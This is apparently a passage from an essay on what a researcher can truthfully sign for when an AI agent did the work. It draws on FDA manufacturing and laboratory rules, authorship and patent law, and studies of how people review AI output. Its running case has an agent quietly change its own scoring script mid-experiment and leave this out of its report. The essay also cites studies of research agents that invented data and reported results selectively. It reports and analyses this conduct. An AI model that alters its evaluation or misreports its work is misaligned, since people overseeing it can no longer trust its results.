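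The 2020 paper, whose seven authors included all five from 2012, reported six new experiments with 5,794 participants in total. In one, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the sum in return for lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged 13, but those who signed first averaged 14.76 and the others 14.48, a difference easily explained by chance. Four experiments used anagrams, some unsolvable, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than was possible had cheated. The sixth repeated the first experiment of 2012 with about twelve times as many people.

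The effect sizes below are differences between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means that people who signed first cheated less.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect size |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2012, mock tax form | 101 | −1.05 |
| 2012, mock tax form | 60 | −0.53 |
| 2012, car mileage | 13,488 | −0.20 |
| 2020, dice | 444 | 0.11 |
| 2020, anagrams | 408 | −0.01 |
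| 2020, anagrams | 442 | 0.05 |
| 2020, anagrams | 743 | −0.05 |
| 2020, anagrams | 2,522 | 0.01 |
| 2020, repeat of the first 2012 experiment | 1,235 | −0.04 |

None of the new effects could be distinguished from zero. The authors also found that, in the old insurance data, the customers who would sign at the bottom had about 15,300 more miles on their cars, on average, than the others before the experiment began. Random assignment of so many people should have made the two groups nearly equal. In 2021, Data Colada, a blog by researchers who check published findings in behavioural science, presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the paper. *Living #100* (Mazar, 2023), a note by one of the paper's authors, dates the retraction notice to September 13, 2021.

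These results concern where people sign. The large repeat experiment left out the group that signed nothing, so it could not test whether signing helps at all. Two comparisons between signing at the bottom and not signing found no difference, while an unpublished experiment found less dishonesty among people who signed first than among those who did not sign. Kristal and colleagues considered this too little evidence for a conclusion. Some laboratory studies have found that honesty pledges, in which people promise beforehand to be truthful, reduce cheating.

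The participants were also reporting on their own performance, so they generally knew whether they were exaggerating. A reviewer of someone else's work may not know enough to tell whether her statement is true. A useful experiment for reviewers would measure whether people who have to sign for a result read more of the logs beforehand.

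## Signing as the person who did the work

"I performed this" is easy to judge when a technician has weighed a sample by hand. When an agent has done most of the work, it is harder to tell whether the signer is claiming to have performed the work or authored it. Performing work means carrying out its steps, such as loading a sample, starting a program or reading a display. Authoring it means originating the idea, method, text or interpretation. Part 11 lists authorship, but not performance, among the possible meanings of a signature, even though GMP requires a signature from whoever performs a laboratory test.

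A chemist who devises a test, runs it and writes it up is both performer and author. In a drug factory these are often different people. The eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) requires one person to prepare and sign the master production record, which contains the instructions for making a product, and another person to check it. A separate record for each batch identifies the workers who performed each significant step, and they may have had no say in the instructions.

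Animal safety studies divide the work in a similar way. A prosector, someone trained to dissect dead animals, examines the body and records the findings on data sheets. The supervising pathologist writes the final report, which summarises the prosector's findings and any of her own. The prosector can vouch for what was in the body, while the pathologist can vouch for her interpretation of it. The FDA has said that both the data sheets and the report count as raw data.

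When a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope, her signed and dated report is the original record. Her notes change often as she refines her diagnosis, so FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) treats only the report as raw data for that examination. Another pathologist can check the report by looking at the same slides.

### Who signs for a test and who signs for an entry

Section 211.194(a)(7) of the GMP regulations requires laboratory records to include the initials or signature of "the person who performs each test" and the dates of the tests. The same records must describe the sample and the method and contain all the data and calculations. The rule does not define "performs", but the meaning is clear enough for a test done by hand.

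The GLP rule in section 58.130(e), reproduced in FindLaw's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study*, requires people to record data directly, promptly and legibly in ink. Whoever enters the data must date each entry and sign or initial it. If one technician reads a thermometer aloud and another writes the number down, the second technician signs, even if she never saw the thermometer.

The rule exempts automated data collection from the signing requirement, but the laboratory must identify "the individual responsible for direct data input" at the time of input. If someone changes an automated entry, the original must remain readable, and the record must show the date, the reason and the individual responsible.

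A person can enter data while knowing very little about the experiment. In the 1980s, some laboratories wanted to treat a computer copy of handwritten data as the raw data if someone had typed it in word for word and verified it. The FDA refused, pointing out that the people who typed up data commonly knew nothing about the conditions in which colleagues had collected it, and might not understand the notes on the handwritten sheets.

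In the test case, the evaluation script calculated an error for each run and the agent combined these into the 12.9% error in its report, so no person entered the figure. If GLP applied, the laboratory would have to name an individual responsible for the input, and the obvious candidate would be the researcher, because she started the agent. An inspector would then know whom to ask, but could not infer that she knew how the script calculated the errors.

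A GMP rule fits the changed evaluation script better. When a laboratory modifies an established test method, section 211.194(b) requires it to record the reason and data verifying that the modified method is at least as accurate and reliable as the old one. To meet this standard in the test case, someone would have to score the same models with both scripts and find out which script made fewer mistakes.

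### When a machine performs a production step

Several GMP rules from 1978 assume that one person performs an operation and another checks it. As companies automated these operations, they asked the FDA how the rules applied when a machine did the work. The FDA answered in *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008).

The underlying policy was not new. In 1978, the FDA had already explained that a machine could replace the first person when ingredients went into a batch, as long as someone verified that the machine was working properly. The 2008 amendments wrote this policy into five provisions:

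| Provision | Operation | When people do the work | When automated equipment does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211.101(c) | Weighing, measuring or dividing ingredients | A second person examines each container | One person makes the checks |
| 211.101(d) | Adding ingredients to a batch | One person adds them, another verifies | One person verifies |
| 211.103 | Calculating yields | One person calculates, another verifies independently | One person verifies |
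| 211.182 | Cleaning and maintaining major equipment | Performer and checker both sign or initial the log | Only the person who verifies signs or initials |
| 211.188(b)(11) | Each significant production step | The record identifies the performer and the supervisor or checker | The record identifies only the checker |

A new paragraph, section 211.68(c), sets the general condition that "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation." The equipment must also meet the other requirements of section 211.68, including routine inspection under a written program.

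When two people clean and check a mixing tank, both sign or initial the equipment log, but when an automated system cleans it, only the person who verified the cleaning signs, and nobody signs as the performer on the machine's behalf. The eCFR's *Batch production and control records* (1978, as amended) treats production steps the same way. This is a useful precedent for agent-run experiments, because a record can show that a machine did something without any person claiming to have done it.

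#### Why the FDA kept a person in the process

Some companies wanted to remove the remaining person as well. They argued that nobody needed to verify the work of a system that had real-time alarms, ran without human intervention, and had been validated, meaning that the company had tested it and shown it to be fit for its purpose. The FDA disagreed because computers malfunction, and a malfunction could destroy critical information or lead to the release of a defective drug. The agency repeated its 1995 view that "no automated system exists that can completely substitute for human oversight and supervision."

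A more ambitious objection was that validation is itself an independent check, and a more reliable one than a person watching the machine, so the person need only confirm that the validation is still in force. The FDA agreed that validation was important but refused to accept it as a substitute for checking the equipment's actual performance. Similarly, even if a developer has shown that an AI agent completes 95% of a set of test tasks correctly, a user still has to check whether it completed her own task correctly.

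Other commenters suggested letting machines do the checking, and one described a system that scans bar codes to confirm that a worker has chosen the right ingredient. The FDA acknowledged that such a system might be possible but would not let automated equipment both perform and check a step. Under this policy, a person would still have to check an AI agent's code even if a second agent had reviewed it.

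The FDA did not expect the person to repeat the machine's work. The proposed text had required someone to verify that the equipment performed operations "accurately", and the agency changed the wording because some companies took this to mean redoing every calculation by hand. It let manufacturers decide how much and how often to check, depending on the complexity of the system. For example, in a biotech process that adds ingredients over a long period, nobody has to witness each addition if the company has a suitable system of oversight. The checker need not be the machine's operator but must have the training and experience to do the checking.

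Under this approach, reading five logs out of 48 might be enough for a machine that does the same thing every time. Five good logs are weaker evidence about the agent's experiment, because the agent changed its own scoring method partway through. If all five came from before the change, or all from after it, the researcher could not have noticed a difference between them.

### Why laboratory tests still need a performer

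The 2008 amendments do not cover laboratory records. Three commenters asked the FDA to include section 211.194, and one worried that leaving it out implied a ban on automated testing. The FDA replied in comment 23 that laboratories may use automated equipment, but that a person typically starts the test and ensures that the right equipment is used and works properly. One person therefore "assists in or oversees" the test, and a second person reviews the records. The agency did not regard this as a machine performing an operation in place of a person.

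In section 211.194(a)(7), "performs" includes choosing the equipment, starting it and making sure that it works, as well as carrying out steps by hand. A laboratory worker can therefore sign as the person who performed a test even if an instrument took all the measurements.

The FDA's reason does not fully explain why it treats factories and laboratories differently. Someone presumably also has to start an automatic tank-cleaning system and ensure that it works, yet nobody signs as the person who cleaned the tank. R.D. McDowall, a consultant on laboratory computing, offered another explanation in R&D World's *FDA GMP Update* (2008): people have to interpret laboratory data, whereas manufacturing data such as pressures and temperatures are fixed. This is plausible, because an analyst may have to decide whether a small bump in a graph is a substance or noise. However, the FDA's reply does not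 mention interpretation.

By writing "typically," the FDA was describing how laboratories usually worked in 2008. It did not discuss a test in which software chooses the method, starts the equipment and decides whether the outcome is acceptable. The cleaning rule has alternative wording for automated work, but section 211.194(a)(7) does not. A laboratory that let software run such a test from beginning to end would still need the signature of a person who performed it, and there might be nobody who could truthfully sign.

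### Whether an agent is like a chromatograph

A chromatograph separates a mixture into its components so that a laboratory can measure the amount of each. A technician using one to test tablets prepares the samples, selects the method, presses start and may then leave for several hours. The researcher likewise typed in a goal, started the agent and left it to work for 20 hours. If the technician can sign "I performed this test", it may seem that the researcher can too.

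The technician, however, knows what the instrument will do because the written method specifies details such as the solvent, flow rate, temperature and calculation. Section 211.194(a)(2) requires the record to state the method and where to find the data that establish its accuracy, and the laboratory must verify that the method is suitable under actual conditions of use. By signing, the technician can therefore vouch that she tested these tablets by this method, including the steps that happened while she was away.

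The researcher gave the agent a question but no method. The agent decided what code to write, which settings to try, how many runs to make and how to count mistakes. When she pressed start, neither the 4,000 lines of code nor the second version of the evaluation script existed, so she could not have known what work she was supposedly about to perform.

The FDA's description of a laboratory test makes the difference clearer. It gives the person three tasks:

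- **Starting the test.** The researcher started the agent, but the agent started each of the 48 runs.
- **Ensuring that the equipment is correct.** She chose the agent. The agent chose or wrote most of the other software, including the revised script that scored some of the runs.
- **Ensuring that the equipment works properly.** She can confirm that the agent finished and delivered a report. To say that it worked properly she would need a standard to compare it with, and there was no written method.

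Laboratory instruments also make decisions. The software of a modern chromatograph finds the peaks in a graph and calculates the area under each, and few technicians could explain exactly how. People also say they ran an experiment when they started a program they don't fully understand and left it running overnight. The technician does not need to understand the algorithm if the laboratory has tested it on samples of known composition and it works the same way on the next sample. But an agent can write different code each time it receives the same goal, so a successful test of last week's code is little evidence that this week's code works.

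Agents differ in how much they decide, and people can limit this. Suppose the researcher had written the evaluation script herself, locked it so the agent couldn't edit it, and listed all 48 runs and their settings in advance. An agent that only started those runs and collected the results would be much more like a chromatograph. She could then reasonably say she had performed the runs with automated help, provided she also checked that they had gone as planned. Anthropic's speed test falls in between, since people set the correctness checks but Claude decided how to rewrite the code.

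The agent in the test case is more like an assistant than an instrument. If a human assistant had received the same question, written the code and made the 48 runs, the assistant would sign as the performer. If the researcher then replaced that signature with her own, the FDA would call it falsification. Using a software assistant that cannot sign does not make her the performer.

### Authorship of a scientific paper

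Scientists often put their names to experiments that other people performed. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has four criteria for authorship, and an author should meet all of them:

1. A substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to the acquisition, analysis or interpretation of its data.
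2. Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Final approval of the version for publication.
4. Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy or integrity.

The first criterion contains an "or", so someone can meet it by designing a study without collecting any data. A technician who does all the measurements but doesn't help write or approve the paper does not qualify as an author, although the authors should acknowledge her. Being named as an author therefore doesn't mean that someone performed the experiment.

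The researcher could become an author in this sense. She asked the question and perhaps suggested how to answer it, which may be a substantial contribution to the design, depending on how much she left to the agent. She would also have to draft the paper or review it critically, and it would be hard to call a review critical if it missed that the agent had scored ten runs differently. She could correct this, for instance by examining the script and redoing the analysis. But reviewing the work afterwards would not make her the person who performed the 48 runs.

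Since 2023, the ICMJE has recommended that journals not list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. This reason applies however much a chatbot contributed. An agent that designed an experiment, collected the data and drafted the paper would have done most of what the first two ICMJE authorship criteria describe, but it still could not be an author. The committee holds human authors responsible for material produced with AI and asks them to disclose how they used it.

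Some journals also publish a statement of what each author did, many of them using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 roles. "Conceptualization" covers the ideas and aims of a study, "software" covers programming, and "investigation" includes performing the experiments. The researcher could claim conceptualization and probably supervision. People in her laboratory could claim software or investigation only for whatever small part they did themselves. Leaving those roles without a human name would be more accurate than assigning them to her just to fill in the form. The paper's text could then explain that an agent wrote the code and made the runs.

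### Inventorship

US patent law separates the idea from the work more than the ICMJE does. An inventor is someone who contributed to the conception of an invention, which courts define as forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Other people can build or test it for the inventor, which is called reduction to practice.

Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV infection with AZT. They sent the compound to scientists at the National Institutes of Health, who tested it on human cells and found that it was active against the virus. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that, for most of the patents in dispute, the government scientists were not joint inventors, because the company's scientists had already conceived the invention and the tests confirmed that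 it worked. Under GMP's rule for laboratory tests, however, whoever ran the tests would sign for them, regardless of who had the idea.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the same court considered whether an AI system can be an inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had filed two patent applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that this means a human being, much as the FDA had read the word in its explanation of Part 11. Inventors must also normally state that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. Thaler had submitted this statement on DABUS's behalf, and the court remarked that nothing in the record showed that an AI system could form beliefs. The court did not decide how to treat inventions that people make with the help of AI.

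The US Patent and Trademark Office has changed its answer to that question. In February 2024, it told examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention, using a test that courts had developed for human co-inventors. In November 2025, it replaced this guidance with a version that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and applies the ordinary standard of conception to the people who use them. Because an AI system cannot be a joint inventor, the co-inventor test applies only if more than one person was involved.

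Calling an AI system a tool does not make its user the inventor of whatever it produces. In the AZT case, the court distinguished a specific solution from "a general goal or research plan". If the researcher thought of the new data filter herself and asked the agent to test it, she is still its inventor even though the agent did the 48 runs. If she only asked the agent to find some way of lowering the error, and it devised the filter, she had a goal but probably did not conceive the invention. It is doubtful that anyone could truthfully sign as the inventor in that case. Even if the filter was her idea, her signature on the patent application would be a claim about that idea and would not support "I performed this" under the agent's report.

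### What the researcher could sign

If the researcher signed "I performed this" under the agent's report, most readers would assume that she made the 48 runs and scored them, or at least that she chose the method and supervised its use. They would also assume that she knew how the evaluation script worked. None of this is true, so she could not honestly sign the statement.

The researcher might defend the sentence by saying that people commonly speak this way. A homeowner says "I built an extension" when a contractor built it, and the head of a laboratory says "we ran the study" without having been in the room. This misleads hardly anyone in conversation, but someone who reads the sentence in a laboratory record may ask her why ten runs were scored by a different method, and she will not know.

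She can truthfully make the narrower claim that she set the question and started the agent. She knows this first-hand, and a reader will not take it to mean that she wrote the code. If the filter was her idea, she can add that. She should not write "I designed the experiment" unless she decided how to compare the models, because most readers would take the design to include the scoring.

She could also perform part of the work herself. If the laboratory kept the 48 trained models, she could read both versions of the evaluation script, choose one, score every model with it and check that the program finished correctly. A computer would do the counting, but she would know the method and would have done what the FDA expects of someone who runs an automated laboratory test. She could then truthfully sign "I performed this" under the new scores, though not under the training runs, and she would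 know whether the 1.1-point drop was real or came from the change in scoring.

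## Signing as a reviewer

The researcher read the agent's report and the logs of five runs, so "I reviewed this" seems a more natural statement for her to sign than "I performed this". For laboratories that test drugs, GMP section 211.194(a)(8), in the eCFR, requires a second person to sign or initial the laboratory records to show that they have reviewed the original records for "accuracy, completeness, and compliance with established standards".

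### What the reviewer of a tablet test checks

Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of tablets, which must contain between 95% and 105% of the amount of drug on the label. The analyst dissolves some tablets and runs the solution through a chromatograph, then runs a reference solution that should contain exactly the labelled amount. The instrument draws a graph with a peak for the drug, whose area grows with the amount present. The tablets give an area of 9,870 and the reference solution 10,000, so the analyst reports 98.7% and the batch passes.

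The wording of this section allows the second person to be anyone other than the analyst. In *Data Integrity in the Chromatography Laboratory, Part V* (LCGC North America, 2018), Mark Newton and R.D. McDowall recommend someone who has performed the same method for a long time. Such a person knows where mistakes tend to happen and can tell from the timing of the steps whether the analyst was rushing.

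The reviewer has to open the original records, which here are the graphs in the chromatograph's software, the balance printouts and the analyst's notes. A summary sheet with "98.7%, pass" is not enough, because the analyst prepared it from those records and may have made a mistake.

To check accuracy, the reviewer traces the 98.7% back to its sources. She checks where the software drew the edges of each peak, compares the weights in the calculation with the balance printouts, and repeats the arithmetic. She also looks up the purity of the reference material, because the summary sheet would not reveal a mistake there. If the analyst assumed 100% but the certificate for that bottle gives 96%, the tablets contain only 94.8% of the labelled amount and the batch fails.

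To check completeness, the reviewer looks for data the analyst left out. GMP requires the record to contain all the data from a test, so the reviewer also needs to see aborted runs, rejected runs and earlier spreadsheet calculations. Suppose the analyst ran the tablets twice, got 94.1% and then 98.7%, and reported only the higher figure. Every number in the report would be accurate, and the reviewer could discover the other run only by opening the software's full list of runs and asking about any that the report omits. A power failure would justify discarding a run, but an unwelcome result would not. The LCGC North America article mentions a laboratory that the FDA cited because nobody had given the reviewer the excluded data.

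The "established standards" include the product's limits, since the same section of the rule uses those words for the standards of strength and purity that a result must meet. A careful reviewer also compares the work with the written method, checking, for example, that the analyst used the prescribed temperature and that the pipette's calibration was current.

Some of this evidence is in the audit trail. The reviewer has to read any changes to a calculation, a sample's identity or the strength of a reference standard, but she can usually skip the record of logins and logouts. Newton and McDowall advise laboratories to specify which entries matter for each method, because reviewers who decide for themselves will be inconsistent.

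Even a thorough reviewer knows the test only through its records. If the analyst took tablets from the wrong bottle and recorded them as the right batch, the graphs, weights and calculations could still all agree. A reviewer's signature therefore attests to less than a witness's. Reviewing can still be a lot of work, and may take longer than the test when a laboratory keeps its data in several unconnected systems.

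### The quality assurance statement in animal studies

GLP, the rule for animal safety studies, requires a different kind of reviewer's signature. Each laboratory must have a quality assurance unit independent of the people who run the study. The unit inspects the study while it is under way and compares the final report with the raw data. Section 58.35(b)(7) requires the unit to prepare and sign a statement for the final report, giving the dates of the inspections and the dates it reported its findings to management and the study director.

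For instance, inspectors might state that they inspected the study on March 3 and reported their findings on March 6. This shows when they did the work, but it does not certify that the results are right, or even that the inspectors found nothing wrong, since they may have reported a serious problem on March 6. A GMP reviewer's signature, by contrast, attests to accuracy and completeness, but it need not show which files the reviewer opened or how long she spent on them.

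The GLP statement is easier to sign honestly because the inspectors know first-hand what they did on March 3. The reader then has to judge whether what they did was enough.

### The agent's experiment by the same standard

GMP does not apply to the researcher's experiment, but its definition of review carries over fairly easily:

| Part of the definition | Tablet test | Agent's experiment | What the researcher did |
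|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | Open the graphs, printouts, notes and audit trail | Open the code, settings and 48 logs | Read five logs |
| Accuracy | Trace the 98.7% back to the peaks and weights | Trace the 12.9% back to the scores of individual runs | Read the figure in the report |
| Completeness | Ask about every run in the software's list | Ask about every run the agent started | Relied on the agent's account |
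| Compliance | Compare the work with the written method and the limits | Compare both versions of the evaluation script with a method fixed beforehand | Had no written method |

By this definition, she has not reviewed the experiment. She could say she reviewed the report, meaning that she read it critically, and some scientists would expect no more. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells its referees to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* But a referee normally reads a paper whose authors know how they got their results. In the test case, no person knows how the results were obtained, and a reader who sees "reviewed" beside the only human name will probably assume that the researcher found out.

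It is also unclear whether she would count as a "second person". She did not perform the runs, so she would not be reviewing her own work, but nobody else performed them either. She is the first human to look at the records. If she wants the protection that a second person gives, she has to ask a colleague to review them.

Reading the report more carefully would not have helped much, because the report does not mention the change to the evaluation script. Research agents do leave out such things. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that carry out research from idea to finished paper. Both sometimes invented data or used only part of the data they were given, and did not mention this in the paper.

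Luo and colleagues then used a language model to look for methodological flaws in the systems' work. Its verdicts were correct 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A human expert might do better in both conditions, but she can't find a choice the paper doesn't mention by reading the paper alone.

### How long it takes to read 4,000 lines

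Software engineers routinely read one another's code before accepting it, and there is some evidence about how fast they can usefully do so. CM Crossroads, a website for software developers, published conclusions from a large case study that compared reviewers' speed with the number of defects they found per line. It recommends reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At more than 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. A blog post by Conley, perhaps citing the same study, reports that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

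At 400 to 500 lines an hour, the agent's 4,000 lines would take the researcher 8 to 10 hours. The case study also advises reviewers to stop after an hour, so she would need about ten sittings. If she had spent all 90 minutes on the code, she could have read 600 to 750 lines, less than a fifth of it.

If each of the 48 logs takes ten minutes to review, they add another eight hours. The full review would then take 16 to 18 hours, almost as long as the agent's 20 hours of work, and delegating would have saved her little time.

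These rates are rough, and some questions need much less reading. If the researcher suspected that the scoring had changed, she could use an ordinary program to list the evaluation script version each run used and show the lines that differ between versions. This might take ten minutes and would cover all 48 runs. But she would have to think of the question first, and the report gave her no reason to.

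### What a sample of five runs can reveal

Section 211.194(a)(8) requires review of "the original records", which most naturally means all of them, and it does not provide for sampling. GMP allows sampling elsewhere. For example, a manufacturer may test representative samples from a shipment of ingredients, and its annual evaluation of a product may cover a representative number of batches.

The arithmetic of the test case shows what the researcher risks by sampling. The agent scored 10 of the 48 runs differently and the other 38 in the same way. Suppose she draws five runs at random. C(48,5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of 48, and C(38,5) is the number of ways to choose five that all come from the 38. The chance that she draws none of the ten affected runs is therefore

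C(38,5) / C(48,5) = 501,942 / 1,712,304 ≈ 0.29.

So in 29% of cases, she would read five logs and see no trace of the problem, however carefully she read them.

She may also open an affected log without noticing anything. The name of a script in the middle of a long log is easy to overlook. If she has a 50% chance of noticing the fault in each affected run she draws, the chance that she misses it altogether rises to 57%. The table gives both figures for larger samples:

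| Runs drawn at random | Chance of drawing no affected run | Chance of missing the fault if she notices it in half of the affected runs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 29% | 57% |
| 12 | 3.9% | 25% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 4.4% |
| 48 | 0% | 0.1% |

She would have to sample at least 12 logs to bring the chance of drawing no affected run below 5%. Bringing the chance of missing the fault below 5% would require reading 25 logs, more than half of the total.

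The last column is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that each log gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice the sign. Someone who doesn't recognise it in one log will probably not recognise it in the next. If the reviewer is equally likely to recognise it everywhere or nowhere, she has a 65% chance of missing it with five logs, and still a 50% chance with 48.

The calculation also assumes a random draw, whereas the first five runs, for example, would all predate the change to the script.

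*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to a whole laboratory. It proposes that independent auditors select pieces of an AI company's research and question the people responsible, who have to explain the work without help from AI. If those people would fail a quarter of the audits, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. A single failure is useful to the auditors because it prompts a closer look at the organisation. The researcher's task is harder because she wants to vouch for one particular result, and finding nothing wrong in five runs does not show that the other 43 are sound.

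#### What no sample can reveal

If the agent made 52 runs and deleted the records of four, the researcher could not find the missing runs by reading the remaining 48 logs, even if each log was accurate. She would need a list that the agent did not write, such as the computing service's record of the jobs it ran.

The researcher also cannot tell from a log of one run how the agent combined the runs. The 12.9% in the report might be an average of all the runs with the filter, or the agent might have picked the best ones. Luo and colleagues found that both systems they tested chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the final test questions, which favours results that happened to come out well. To detect this kind of selection, the researcher would have to recalculate the 12.9% from the complete set of scores.

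### How carefully people review AI work

The calculations above assume a diligent reader. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

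By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
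| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code and had no objection, but it seems more likely that reviewers had run out of time than that the additional code needed no comment.

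The share of pull requests that engineers later had to undo did not increase. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although He and colleagues caution that the measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The result is even less reassuring for research. A faulty change to a product may crash it, and then somebody undoes the change. If an agent changes how it scores an experiment, everything still runs and the only consequence is a wrong number.

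Public software projects show a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues examined the projects of 224 organisations and counted reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines of changed code. By June 2026, the rate for pull requests with traces of AI use had fallen to 36% of its level in early 2024, before AI agents were in common use. The rate for other pull requests had fallen to 46%. Reviewers commented less on both kinds because they had more to read. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, found that developers closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review.

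#### Whether people are more careful when they know that AI did the work

Reviewers may spend more time on work labelled as AI-generated without reading it more thoroughly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to study 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Each person reviewed four files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. Some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool, although people had written all the original code. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But the jumps between the points where their eyes rested were no shorter, which suggests that they did not read more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

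Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The researcher is in a similar position, because accepting the report takes no effort and checking it means opening 4,000 lines of code.

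The effect can be large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and a real product might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways.

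*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a milder effect in an experiment with people from the US Military Academy and the general public. Participants answered an identification task themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. They switched to a wrong suggestion in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The task differs too much from the radiologists' for a direct comparison, but committing to an answer first may have helped. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this precaution reduced over-reliance.

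These two experiments measured errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. The fault in the agent's experiment can lead to an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. The report contained no wrong statement about the evaluation script for the researcher to reject. Before opening the report, she could have written down how the agent ought to score the runs and what she would need to see to believe the result. She would then have had a reason to look for the script.

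*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect that errors in research done by AI will be harder to spot than those in human research. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output. This rewards work that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people overlook. The argument is plausible but does not establish how common such errors are, and the paper acknowledges that many errors in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch.

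#### What a thorough review costs

Kirgis and colleagues arranged unusually well-informed reviews of agents' work. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the AI model. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method could work.

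The experts knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study also covered only two papers and had no group of hurried reviewers for comparison, so it can't show how many of the flaws a quicker reading would have missed. It does give an idea of the effort such grading requires, which is days of work by an expert on the exact question. That is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

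### Whether a second AI system can be the second person

Since people have little time, a laboratory may want another AI system to review the agent's work. Under GMP, this cannot replace review by a second person, because an AI system cannot hold a signature and the exception for automated production steps does not cover laboratory records.

A laboratory outside GMP can decide for itself whether to accept an AI reviewer. An AI can go through all 4,000 lines and all 48 logs far faster than a person. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent had instructions to double-check work it delegated to other agents. Those agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

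AI reviewers were worse at judging the research as a whole. They raised many of the same objections to the agents' papers as the human experts did, but listed the most damaging ones alongside many minor points. They were also too lenient. The agents' own review system mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, the study could not test whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad.

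Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding without proof that it is adequate. Human review may not be adequate either, as the silent approvals at the software company suggest. An AI reviewer might find more errors than an exhausted person, although two AI models may share the same blind spots. But a researcher who did not review the logs cannot truthfully sign "I reviewed the logs", even if an AI system reviewed them well.

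The researcher can still use the AI reviewer to decide where to look. Some laboratory software already flags changed records so that reviewers don't have to search for them. These flags follow a fixed rule and appear whenever a record changes, whereas an AI reviewer might not mention the change. If the AI reviewer reports that run 23 used a different evaluation script, the researcher can open both scripts, see the difference and sign for what she found. If it reports that all 48 runs are in order, she can't tell from the report alone whether they are.

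## Signing to approve and to take responsibility

A hospital director can approve the purchase of a scanner without having tested one, and a newspaper editor can answer for an article that a reporter wrote. Neither has to claim to have done or checked the work. The researcher did not make the 48 runs and has not reviewed most of them, so "I approve this" and "I am responsible for this" may look like easier statements to sign.

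Approval is a decision that something may go ahead, made by someone with the authority to refuse. For example, a clerk who signs for parcels that would leave the warehouse anyway is only acknowledging them.

Taking responsibility can be a promise to answer for the outcome. This can mean explaining what happened, putting it right or bearing the cost, and a signer may be able to do only some of these. A newspaper editor, for example, can explain a mistake and print a correction, but the owner will usually pay any damages.

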